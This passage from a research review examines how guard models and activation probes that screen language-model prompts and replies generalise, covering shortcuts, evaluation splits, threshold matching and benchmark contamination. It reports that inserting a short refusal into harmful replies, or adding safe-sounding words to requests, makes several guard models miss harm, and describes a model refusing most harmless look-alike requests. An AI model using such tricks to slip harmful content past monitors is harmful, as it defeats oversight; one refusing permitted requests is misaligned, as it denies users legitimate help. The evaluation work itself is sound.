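The score is high for words that are common and appear much more often in one class of prompt than in the other. The strongest signs of a safe prompt were features of a question, which have nothing to do with safety. This happened because a language model had written many of the examples and tended to phrase safe prompts as questions and harmful ones as commands.

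WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, generally flagged random strings of words more often when the strings contained more words typical of harmful prompts. When the researchers added words typical of safe prompts to 683 harmful requests, WildGuard missed up to 20 of them and NemoGuard up to 135. Judging by their recall on the same benchmark, they would have missed about 5 and 40 without the additions. These effects are real, but WildGuard still caught at least 97% of the altered requests. The random strings are also a doubtful test, because it isn't obvious whether a guard model should flag alarming words that don't form a sentence.

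The same paper reports the precision and recall of six guard models on XSTest. The false positive rates calculated from these figures range from about 1% for WildGuard to about 30% for the strictest model, all below the 40% to 80% for Wang's probes.

In WildGuard's training data, words typical of safe prompts made up 33% of the average safe prompt and under 10% of the average harmful one. In XSTest they made up 29% of the safe prompts and 36% of the harmful ones. A classifier that only counted these words would have tended to rate XSTest's harmful prompts as slightly safer than its safe ones, yet WildGuard caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged about 3 of the 250 safe ones. It must have used something else, at least on these short and fairly clear prompts. On OR-Bench, where safe prompts contain many more of the words typical of harmful ones, its precision was only 40%. Tasawong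 and colleagues attribute the difference to the change in vocabulary, which is plausible, but the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

They also tried to subtract the shortcut. For each prompt $X$, they shuffled the words to destroy the meaning, ran the guard model on the result, and reduced the original output $f(X)$ accordingly:

$$f_{\text{adjusted}}(X) = f(X) - \alpha\,\lambda\, f(\text{shuffled } X)$$

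Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and $\lambda$ depends on the share of label-typical words in the prompt. At full strength, correcting for words typical of harmful prompts raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words typical of safe prompts lowered precision and raised recall. The words had led to some correct verdicts as well as some errors, so removing their influence without otherwise improving the model mostly exchanged false positives for false negatives, or the reverse.

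### Refusals as a sign of safety

A shortcut had a larger effect when guard models checked a language model's replies. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) examined the training data for WildGuard and GuardReasoner. WildGuard's set contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GuardReasoner's set, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

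The pattern arises because developers of such datasets tend to collect harmless replies from models that refuse harmful prompts, and harmful replies from models that comply. But a reply can contain a refusal and still give harmful instructions. The datasets rarely include such replies, so a guard model trained on this data can match the labels by classifying any reply that contains a refusal as safe.

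The researchers inserted a short refusal into 282 harmful replies from WildGuard's test set, changing nothing else. They tried three versions of the refusal and counted the replies whose label changed from "harmful" to "unharmful" under at least one of them. As a control, they did the same with three non-refusal sentences. The last column gives the result after a repair to seven of the models.

| Guard model | Verdicts changed by a refusal (%) | Changed by another sentence (%) | Changed by a refusal, after repair (%) |
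|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6 | 5.3 | not repaired |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9 | 3.6 | not repaired |

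The percentages are shares of all 282 replies, including those a guard model missed from the start. WildGuard initially caught 67.4%, so the refusals undid more than half of its correct detections. Its figure on a second test set was 54.8%. For some of the other models, such as Qwen3Guard 8B, the refusals had little more effect than an irrelevant sentence.

For the two Nemotron models, the developers added 5,200 varied safe replies to the training data, many of which offered other help or explained the danger instead of simply refusing. These models were barely affected, which fits the idea that the lopsided data caused the shortcut. This doesn't prove it, because the models differ in other ways too, and the researchers did not train the same model separately on each kind of data.

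This shortcut involves more than matching a keyword. A fragment of the inserted sentence without the refusal changed none of WildGuard's verdicts, and fuller refusals changed more of them than partial ones. WildGuard had apparently learned something about what a refusal means, but misapplied it when judging harm. A classifier can thus respond to more than individual words and still fail to judge harm. Mistaking the whole reply for a refusal does not fully explain the guard models' errors either. Five of them also report whether a reply is a refusal, and when an insertion changed the harm verdict, the refusal verdict also changed in only 19% to 66% of cases.

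Feng and colleagues repaired the models without retraining them. They looked for a small set of internal components that produced the error. An on-off switch for each component, $m$, divides the network into a part that stays on ($M$) and a part that would be removed ($1-M$), and the method chooses the switches to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{corr}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(M) + \lambda_{\text{sc}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sc}}(1-M) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

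The first term is small if the components left on give the desired verdicts, and the second is small if the removed components reproduce the mistaken ones. The third keeps the set of removed components small. For most of the models, the examples were 300 cases in which a refusal had changed the verdict and 150 ordinary replies. The researchers then permanently disabled the selected components, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, depending on the model.

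Across the seven models, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. It fell by a similar proportion on two other test sets, and the models still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. Recall on unaltered harmful replies rose, but so did the false positive rate for some models, which the averages partly obscure. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, the published scores imply that this rate rose from about 6% to 12%. For WildGuard, it rose from about 2% to 3%.

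### Same vocabulary, different purpose

Matched pairs, which HateCheck and XSTest both use, give a rough measure of how much a classifier depends on the feature each pair shares. If it responds only to that feature, its recall over the pairs will equal its false positive rate, even if its accuracy elsewhere is high. The larger the difference between the two rates, the more the classifier uses information other than that feature. Wang's cleaned prompts hold the sentence form fixed, while XSTest's pairs keep much of the vocabulary, so a classifier can do well on one test and badly on the other.

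Liu, Sun and colleagues ran a paired test on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model that they had trained to refuse harmful requests. They sampled 150 harmful prompts and created a harmless counterpart for each, keeping the sensitive vocabulary but changing the purpose to one such as education or defensive security. Because the model is a chat model and not a separate classifier, the test gives only indirect evidence about safety filters.

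After standard reinforcement learning, the model withheld help on 98.67% of the harmful prompts and 94.67% of the harmless ones, so it could hardly distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that used the same sensitive words. It still solved 91.8% of the problems on a mathematics test, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. The test cannot show whether the model was reacting to the words or to the topic, since prompts that share sensitive words usually share a topic. The 94.67% figure is slightly broader than a refusal rate because it counts any harmless request that did not get a full and direct answer.

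To fix this, the researchers add matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to the training data. Their program hides one token of a harmful prompt at a time and measures how much the probability of a refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request around the most influential tokens, and training rewards the model for answering it helpfully. A further step makes refusals depend less on formatting. After this training, the model withheld help on 98.00% of the harmful prompts and 32.67% of the harmless ones, which widened the gap between the two rates from 4 to 65 percentage points.

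The same procedure produced both the harmless test prompts and the harmless training prompts, which probably exaggerates the improvement. Results on tests from other sources also improved, though by less. The rate at which the model wrongly withheld help fell from 70% to 29% on 100 of XSTest's safe prompts, and from 94% to 47% on 100 prompts from FalseReject, another set of harmless requests that look harmful. However, the average defence rate on three sets of harmful prompts also fell, from 99.9% to 97.1%. The model still reacts to alarming words, but clearly less than before.

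Matched examples have also helped activation probes. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that look for malicious instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Text length and position in the conversation were enough for an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation, without the model's activations. Standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like an attack. Adding such texts to the training data as harmless examples reduced that rate to between 3% and 16% across six models. The improved probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for a probe trained without the extra examples. Those figures come from applications the probes had seen in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught depended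 on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold.

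## How is the gap between familiar and unfamiliar requests measured?

Wang and colleagues trained probes that were almost perfect on held-out prompts from the training collections but missed most of the harmful prompts in two other collections. The same classifier can therefore score very well or very badly depending on the test prompts.

As a formula, the generalisation gap for any measure of performance $M$ is

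$$G = M_{\text{familiar}} - M_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

$M$ can be accuracy, AUC or recall. For recall, the false positive rate must be the same on both tests. Let $R(\tau)$ be recall at threshold $\tau$ and $F(\tau)$ the false positive rate. The gap in recall at a false positive rate of $\alpha$ is

$$G_\alpha = R_{\text{familiar}}(\tau_1) - R_{\text{unfamiliar}}(\tau_2), \qquad F_{\text{familiar}}(\tau_1) = F_{\text{unfamiliar}}(\tau_2) = \alpha$$

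The two thresholds may differ. In the invented table near the start, recall fell from 90% to 60% while the false positive rate rose from 2% to 5%. The 30-point drop in recall probably understates the gap, because a threshold strict enough to bring the false positive rate back to 2% would usually push recall below 60%. But an operator normally uses one threshold for all traffic, and so gets both lower recall and more false positives on unfamiliar requests.

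### What a gap costs an operator

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier has a false positive rate of 1%. The table compares two cases, one in which all the harmful requests are familiar and one in which none are.

| | Familiar harm | Unfamiliar harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 40% |
| Harmful requests caught | 900 | 400 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 600 |
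| False alarms (1% of 999,000) | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 3.8% |

The classifier misses six times as many harmful requests in the second case, but an operator who watches only the number of flags would hardly notice, because that number falls by less than 5%, from 10,890 to 10,390.

If a classifier catches 90% of familiar harmful requests and 40% of unfamiliar ones, its overall recall depends on the mix it receives. Recall would be 80% if a fifth of the harmful requests were unfamiliar, and 65% if half were. Operators rarely know this share, so they can't work out how many harmful requests they are missing, even from an exact measurement of the gap.

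### Four ways to test a classifier

The easiest test to run is a random held-out split. A developer shuffles the labelled examples, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this, typically five times, so that each example is tested once. A good result shows that the classifier has done more than memorise individual examples, but very little about how it handles unfamiliar requests, because the test items share their sources, style and labelling rules with the training items.

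*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) adds that several popular public collections repeat outdated attack templates and contrast them with greetings and simple factual questions. A detector that looks for a few suspicious words can do well on a random split of such data. Near-copies of a prompt can also land on both sides of the split. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, checks for this by grouping prompts when the five-character fragments they share make up at least 80% of all the fragments in either, and keeping each group on one side of the split. The paper acknowledges that this check misses thorough paraphrases.

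Researchers can instead test on a whole dataset that was held out of training. This better imitates what happens after release, but the result depends on how much the held-out dataset differs from the training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) withheld each of four families of attack in turn and found almost no drop in performance, with mean recall of 99.98% and no false positives. The detector may be very good, or the families may resemble one another. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so only the attacks were unfamiliar.

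A test set also needs enough harmless items to measure false positives. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains on four sources of jailbreaks and tests on five others, but about 97% of its 3,296 test items are positive. That leaves roughly 100 harmless ones, too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 3%.

Newly written prompts are the best protection against a classifier that has memorised published tests, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses them alongside public benchmarks. Researchers can also run them on a finished product without access to its training data. The drawback is that the writers decide how hard the prompts are, and a prompt that is new to one classifier may be familiar to another. Meta built an in-house test to be out-of-distribution for its own detector, PromptGuard,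 so *LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports no competitors' scores on it.

Finally, researchers can leave a whole kind of harm or attack out of a classifier's training data and then test the classifier on it. This is the most controlled of the four designs. If they also train a copy with the missing examples restored, they can run both classifiers on the same test items, and any difference in the items' difficulty cancels out. The design requires training new classifiers, so it shows how a training method generalises but not how a guard model that a company has already released would perform. The underlying language model's pretraining data may also have included the withheld subject.

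### Holding out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the results of activation probes differ between random splits and held-out datasets. He combined 18 public datasets, which total about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The samples include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections hidden in emails or software output, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless material such as company emails. For this test, he merged one small dataset into a closely related one, leaving 17. His main probe was a logistic regression on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message.

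Five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then trained 17 probes, each on every dataset but one, and tested each probe on the dataset missing from its training data. He calls this leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. Formally, for dataset $D_i$ in the whole collection $\mathcal{D}$, the result is

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is a classifier whose training data excluded $D_i$. The AUC over all the pooled predictions was 0.912.

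A drop of 8.4 points may not sound like much. In terms of ranking, though, the probe scored a harmless sample above a harmful one in about 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in about 8.8% with the dataset held out, or 22 times as often. The result was similar or worse for probes on three other models:

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
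| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUCs for the smallest model imply a gap of 16.9 points, so one of its figures is probably wrong. The four probes scored almost the same in cross-validation, but the two Qwen probes did much worse than the other two on unfamiliar sources.

Six of the datasets came with an official test set. For these, Fomin could compare a probe trained on other samples from the same dataset with one trained on none of them. The table gives accuracy for the Llama probe.

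| Dataset | Content | Source in training (%) | Source held out (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |
| deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| enron | Company emails, all harmless | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
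| jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them may be due to sampling, but the larger ones are probably real. Unfamiliarity also produces false alarms. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails when its training data included similar emails and 17.4% when it did not.

The average also hides failures that differ between models. When each dataset was held out of training in turn, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests but only 42.8% of HarmBench's. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of malicious instructions planted in software output, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

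Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, which may have made the probes' task artificially easy in cross-validation. A probe that recognises which dataset a sample came from can often label it correctly from that alone. Fomin therefore looked at the six mixed datasets separately. He set aside one in which 95% of the samples are malicious, and the weighted gap in accuracy across the other five was still 12.5 points, so single-class datasets cannot explain the whole gap.

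A second reason for caution is that the overall AUC pools scores from 17 different probes. Two probes can each rank their own samples well but score them on different scales, and this mismatch could explain part of the drop from 0.996 to 0.912. It can't explain all of it, because AUC within the individual mixed datasets ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655.

Holding out one dataset can also be too easy a test if a similar one stays in the training data. Fomin checked this by withholding whole categories. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench averaged 71.1% when he withheld one of them at a time and 44.6% when he withheld both. For jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, withholding the whole category instead of one dataset lowered accuracy by only about one point. Leave-one-dataset-out results therefore depend on which other datasets are in the collection. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled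 AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, is narrow because the sample is large, and it is a poor guide to performance on an eighteenth source.

### Did the probes learn to recognise datasets?

Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time when given the output of a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% of the time when given the model's raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, few of them active at once. These features are easier to interpret than raw activations.

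The activations therefore contain plenty of information about a sample's source. A safety probe could use it as a shortcut, but the result doesn't show that any probe did. To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin measured whether each feature kept its weight when he removed a dataset from training. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

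$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.1 when the developer leaves out each of three datasets in turn. Its retention is $0.1/2.0 = 0.05$, so nearly all its apparent value came from the third dataset. A feature that tracked harmful intent should have a retention near 1.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the Llama probe (28%) were shortcuts, as were 22 of the 50 in the Gemma probe (44%). The cut-off is fairly arbitrary. For Llama, the share of shortcuts falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

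Removing the 14 features lowered the average AUC across the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features seem to have replaced them, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The result may also weaken the case for the retention measure, because when two features carry the same information, a small change in the training data can shift weight from one to the other. A feature may therefore lose its weight without having been a shortcut.

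Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier depend less on the source of its data, the first six below on the Llama probe and the last on the Gemma probe.

| Method | Change with datasets held out (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
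| Weight samples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight samples by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give categories of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give harmful and harmless samples equal weight | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the methods came close to closing the gap. Fomin compares the changes they produced with the 8.4-point difference in AUC, although most or all of those changes appear to be in accuracy. He did not try every setting of each method, so better versions may exist.

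Deleting the 16 directions that identify datasets was the most informative of these attempts. Deleting 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points on average, so the dataset directions also carried some information that the probe needed. Deleting them raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that information about source and information about harm partly overlap inside the model. If he is right, developers can't simply delete the information about source without losing some of the information about harm.

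### Why false positive rates have to match

Fomin's comparison of his probe with PromptGuard 2, a later version of Meta's detector, shows that recall alone can be misleading. At its default threshold, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, while PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5%. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless samples, compared with 0.4% for PromptGuard 2. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold until it flagged only 0.4% of harmless samples, it caught 20.4% of the jailbreaks, fewer than half as many as PromptGuard 2.

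False-positive rates matched on one set of harmless prompts can diverge on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used twelve families of published jailbreaks to test detectors that read a language model's internal signals. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the user prompts, depending on the language model.

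That error made the detectors look much better than they were. With the Dolly threshold, a linear probe on Llama 2 caught 95.4% of the jailbreaks but flagged 19.8% of one set of real users' harmless prompts. After Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold on real-user prompts, the probe's recall was 70.5% at a target false positive rate of 5%, and 36.3% at a target of 1%. Across all the models, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% recall at the 1% target, even though the best average AUC was 0.962. On one family of jailbreaks, a detector's recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as its false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so a small difference in false positive rate between two tests could create or hide a large gap in recall.

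A smaller experiment had a similar problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) chose thresholds that produced no alerts on 192 harmless replies from each of two AI models. When the request templates and source formats changed, the same thresholds flagged 15 of 192 new harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

A fair comparison therefore requires resetting the threshold for each test. Goehausen and Sousa did this by adjusting their detector to match competitors' published false positive rates on individual datasets. They concede that choosing a threshold on the same items they then score makes the result slightly too favourable. Choosing it on a separate set of harmless items from the same source would avoid this.

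The harmless items also need to be comparable. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses one test whose harmless prompts are written to look like attacks and another without deliberate look-alikes. A threshold that flags 1% of the look-alikes will usually be much stricter than one that flags 1% of ordinary prompts, so equal rates on the two tests would not mean the same thing.

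### Other reasons for a drop

**The new items may simply be harder.** A prompt with a subtle purpose would be difficult even for a classifier trained on many like it. Unfamiliar items can also be easier, which produces a negative gap. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that classifiers checking a model's replies did better on the out-of-distribution test, but the developers had made that test unfamiliar to a different classifier, which checks users' prompts. They also suspect that some of the test's jailbreaks damaged the model's replies, leaving odd-looking text that was easy to flag.

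Testing an earlier version of the same model can help to estimate how much of a gap arises because one set of questions is harder. In a study of question answering, *CoEval* (2026) describes a small model fine-tuned to memorise 200 public science questions. It got all of them right but only 74% of 100 fresh questions. Before fine-tuning, it scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the fresh ones. *CoEval* subtracts this earlier gap of about 10 points from the fine-tuned model's 26 and attributes the remaining 16 to memorisation. This assumes that the difference in difficulty would lower the model's score by as many points after fine-tuning as before. That assumption is uncertain, but the subtraction is better than attributing all 26 points to memorisation.

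**Public benchmarks may have been in the training data.** Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that some publicly released base models, the raw models that developers fine-tune, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Goehausen and Sousa think widely indexed prompt-injection datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of modern models, including the model their own detector uses.

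Memorisation can distort the measured gap in either direction. If a guard model has memorised a public benchmark, its score there is too high, and its drop on new prompts will make it seem to generalise worse than it does. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the dataset treated as unfamiliar may itself have been memorised, which would make the gap too small. Fomin's datasets are all public, so the AUC of 0.912 may be somewhat too high. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) reports that image models' scores on old benchmarks have tracked their scores on fresh tests made by the same procedure, but warns that contamination is a much larger risk for language models trained on the whole internet.

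New wording doesn't guarantee unfamiliar content. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, had a language model write 50 test prompts for their detector and acknowledge that it may have reproduced publicly known attacks. One version of the detector reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.87 on these prompts and 0.667 on 200 from a public benchmark. A classifier that flagged every prompt in a half-harmful set would also score 0.667. The two tests differ in content, difficulty and possible leakage, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to generalisation alone.

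**The test's labels may follow a different policy from the classifier's.** Fomin tested a detector from the company Protect AI and found that it caught none of the plain harmful requests. But Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a tool for detecting prompt injections, so a dangerous question that doesn't try to override a model's instructions is outside its task. A recall of 0% on such questions is roughly what its developers should want, and it doesn't show that the detector fails to generalise.

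Most disagreements about policy are subtler than this. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of test items whose original labels contradicted the researchers' safety policy. The researchers changed some of these labels but stress that the original ones were not necessarily wrong, because each benchmark defines harm differently and may label a prompt, a reply or both. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) likewise describes inconsistent policies across benchmarks and guard models. Its classifier has a third label, "Controversial", for borderline items. Counting those items as unsafe fits one strict benchmark better, while other benchmarks accept borderline prompts on the assumption that the model will answer them safely. An evaluator can therefore raise or lower the same classifier's score by counting this label differently.

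*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) avoids mixing policies by taking each item's label from that item's own dataset. It presents a text once with a rule the text breaks and once with a rule from the same dataset that the text does not break. The probe must therefore classify whether the text breaks a stated rule, which is a different task from classifying whether a request is harmful in general.

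## How do public guard models do on newly written requests?

Richard Young tested ten public guard models on newly written requests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The accuracy of the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B, fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Young's 1,445 prompts fall into 21 categories. The public ones consist of 800 harmful prompts, mostly published jailbreaks, and 500 harmless ones. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful and only 10 are harmless. (In the paper's first version, the table of sources adds up to 1,545, because its harmless column contains 610 prompts but gives a total of 510. The counts in the error analysis fit 1,445 and imply the split given here.)

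Accuracy, the measure behind the headline figures, depends on this mix. If a share $h$ of the prompts is harmful, and a model has recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = hR + (1-h)(1-F)$$

Harmful prompts make up 62% of the public set and 93% of the new one. A model with a recall of 22% and a false positive rate of 3% on both sets would be about 51% accurate on the public prompts and 27% accurate on the new ones, even though it detected harmful prompts equally well in both.

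The last two columns below show recall separately from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. They are calculated from each model's accuracy on all harmful prompts and its accuracy on each set. They are ranges because the paper doesn't state how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model passed. Young gives separate public and new scores for nine of the ten models. WildGuard's scores are inconsistent by about five prompts, so its ranges are rougher.

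| Guard model | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Reported gap (points) | Recall, public (%) | Recall, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
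| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 48–49 | 22–30 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 83–85 | 37–44 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 90–91 | 29–36 |

Qwen3Guard's recall fell as much as its accuracy, so the mix of prompts doesn't explain the drop. Four other models also clearly caught a smaller share of the new harmful prompts. For the remaining four, the difference in recall is small or uncertain. Nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's reported 26-point gap comes from the mix. The model missed more than three quarters of the harmful prompts in both sets.

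### Why a small gap can be a bad sign

Most operators would probably be better off with Granite Guardian 3.3 8B than with the older Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, even though the newer model's gap was much larger, at 38 points. It caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts and far more of the public ones, and it wrongly blocked at most 12% of the harmless prompts. The older model caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly blocked 25.7% of the harmless ones. Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Llama Guard 3 1B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where an operator expects novel attacks, because their gaps were the smallest, and both did catch more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard did.

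A classifier that flagged prompts at random would have no gap, and Llama Guard 3 1B comes close to random flagging on another test. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples, roughly half of them harmful. In every domain, Llama Guard 3 1B caught between 44% and 53% of the harmful examples, and its precision works out at about 50%, so it flagged harmful and harmless examples at about the same rate.

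### How much weight the new prompts can bear

Because there are only 145 new prompts, Young puts the margin of error at about 8.2 percentage points either way. That is too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop, but it is larger than the gap for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Ten harmless prompts are too few to measure a false positive rate, so nobody can compare recall on the two sets at the same false positive rate.

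A more serious problem is that some of the new prompts labelled harmful may not be. Of the 135 with that label, 75 are framed as research or business requests. The table gives the error rates for the main categories, averaged over the models.

| Category | Prompts | Errors (%) | Passed as safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New: business framing | 28 | 96.8 | 87.3 |
| New: edge of policy | 10 | 88.9 | 87.8 |
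| New: social engineering | 10 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
| New: research framing | 47 | 76.6 | 73.8 |
| Public: jailbreaks from real use | 401 | 56.9 | 45.9 |
| Public: JailbreakBench requests | 100 | 8.9–27.8 | 7.8–24.4 |

One of Young's examples from the new set is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. A would-be attacker or any security manager might ask this, and a guard model that reads a single message cannot tell which of them sent it. Allowing the question seems right under both methodical and lenient policies.

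A "miss" on such a prompt may therefore reflect a disagreement about policy rather than a failure to generalise. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the guard models' developers may have used a different standard. The prompts also came from the study itself, and Young acknowledges that they may be biased towards styles of attack he expected to succeed.

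The public jailbreaks complicate the comparison too. The models misclassified more than half of those from real use, even though these prompts date from 2022 and 2023 and anyone could have trained on them. Publication alone evidently doesn't make a prompt easy to catch, and the new prompts may differ from the public ones in difficulty as well as familiarity. Young says contamination may have caused the gap but concedes that the data can't prove it.

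Some of the errors also arose because the study used a rule-based program to extract a verdict from each model's reply, and the program didn't always find one. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and passed 12.5%, so the other 37.6% apparently produced no usable verdict. Software that blocked every prompt without a clear "safe" verdict would have stopped 87.5% of the harmful prompts, along with 34% of the harmless ones. Granite Guardian apparently answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its replies, and Nemotron did so in 13.6%. Young identified these replies automatically by their length and style, and checked a sample by hand.

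The instructions around each prompt also affected accuracy. Young ran five models with seven templates, and ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. Stability across templates is a poor guide to generalisation, because Qwen3Guard also had the largest drop on new prompts, though Young takes such stability as a sign that a model has learned what harm means.

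### Agreement with labels on 79,331 samples

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 models on 79,331 samples from four public datasets. This much larger test avoids the problem of sample size but measures something different. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Guard model | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Recall, HarmBench (%) | Recall, RealToxicityPrompts (%) |
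|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard 4B | 84.0 | 46 | 100 | 80 |
| WildGuard 7B | 73.8 | 33 | 100 | 67 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 68.8 | 25 | 99 | 62 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3 | 11 | 92 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9 | 7 | 81 | 20 |

Harsh and colleagues emphasise that some larger models missed up to 75% of the unsafe samples. But those models also flagged far fewer harmless ones, so part of the difference comes from the choice of threshold. Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. Counting it as safe lowers Qwen Guard's recall from 83.97% to 46.75% and its false positive rate to about 7%, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's. At that rate, Qwen Guard still catches nearly twice as many unsafe samples as gpt-oss-safeguard, but the difference between them is much smaller than in the headline figures.

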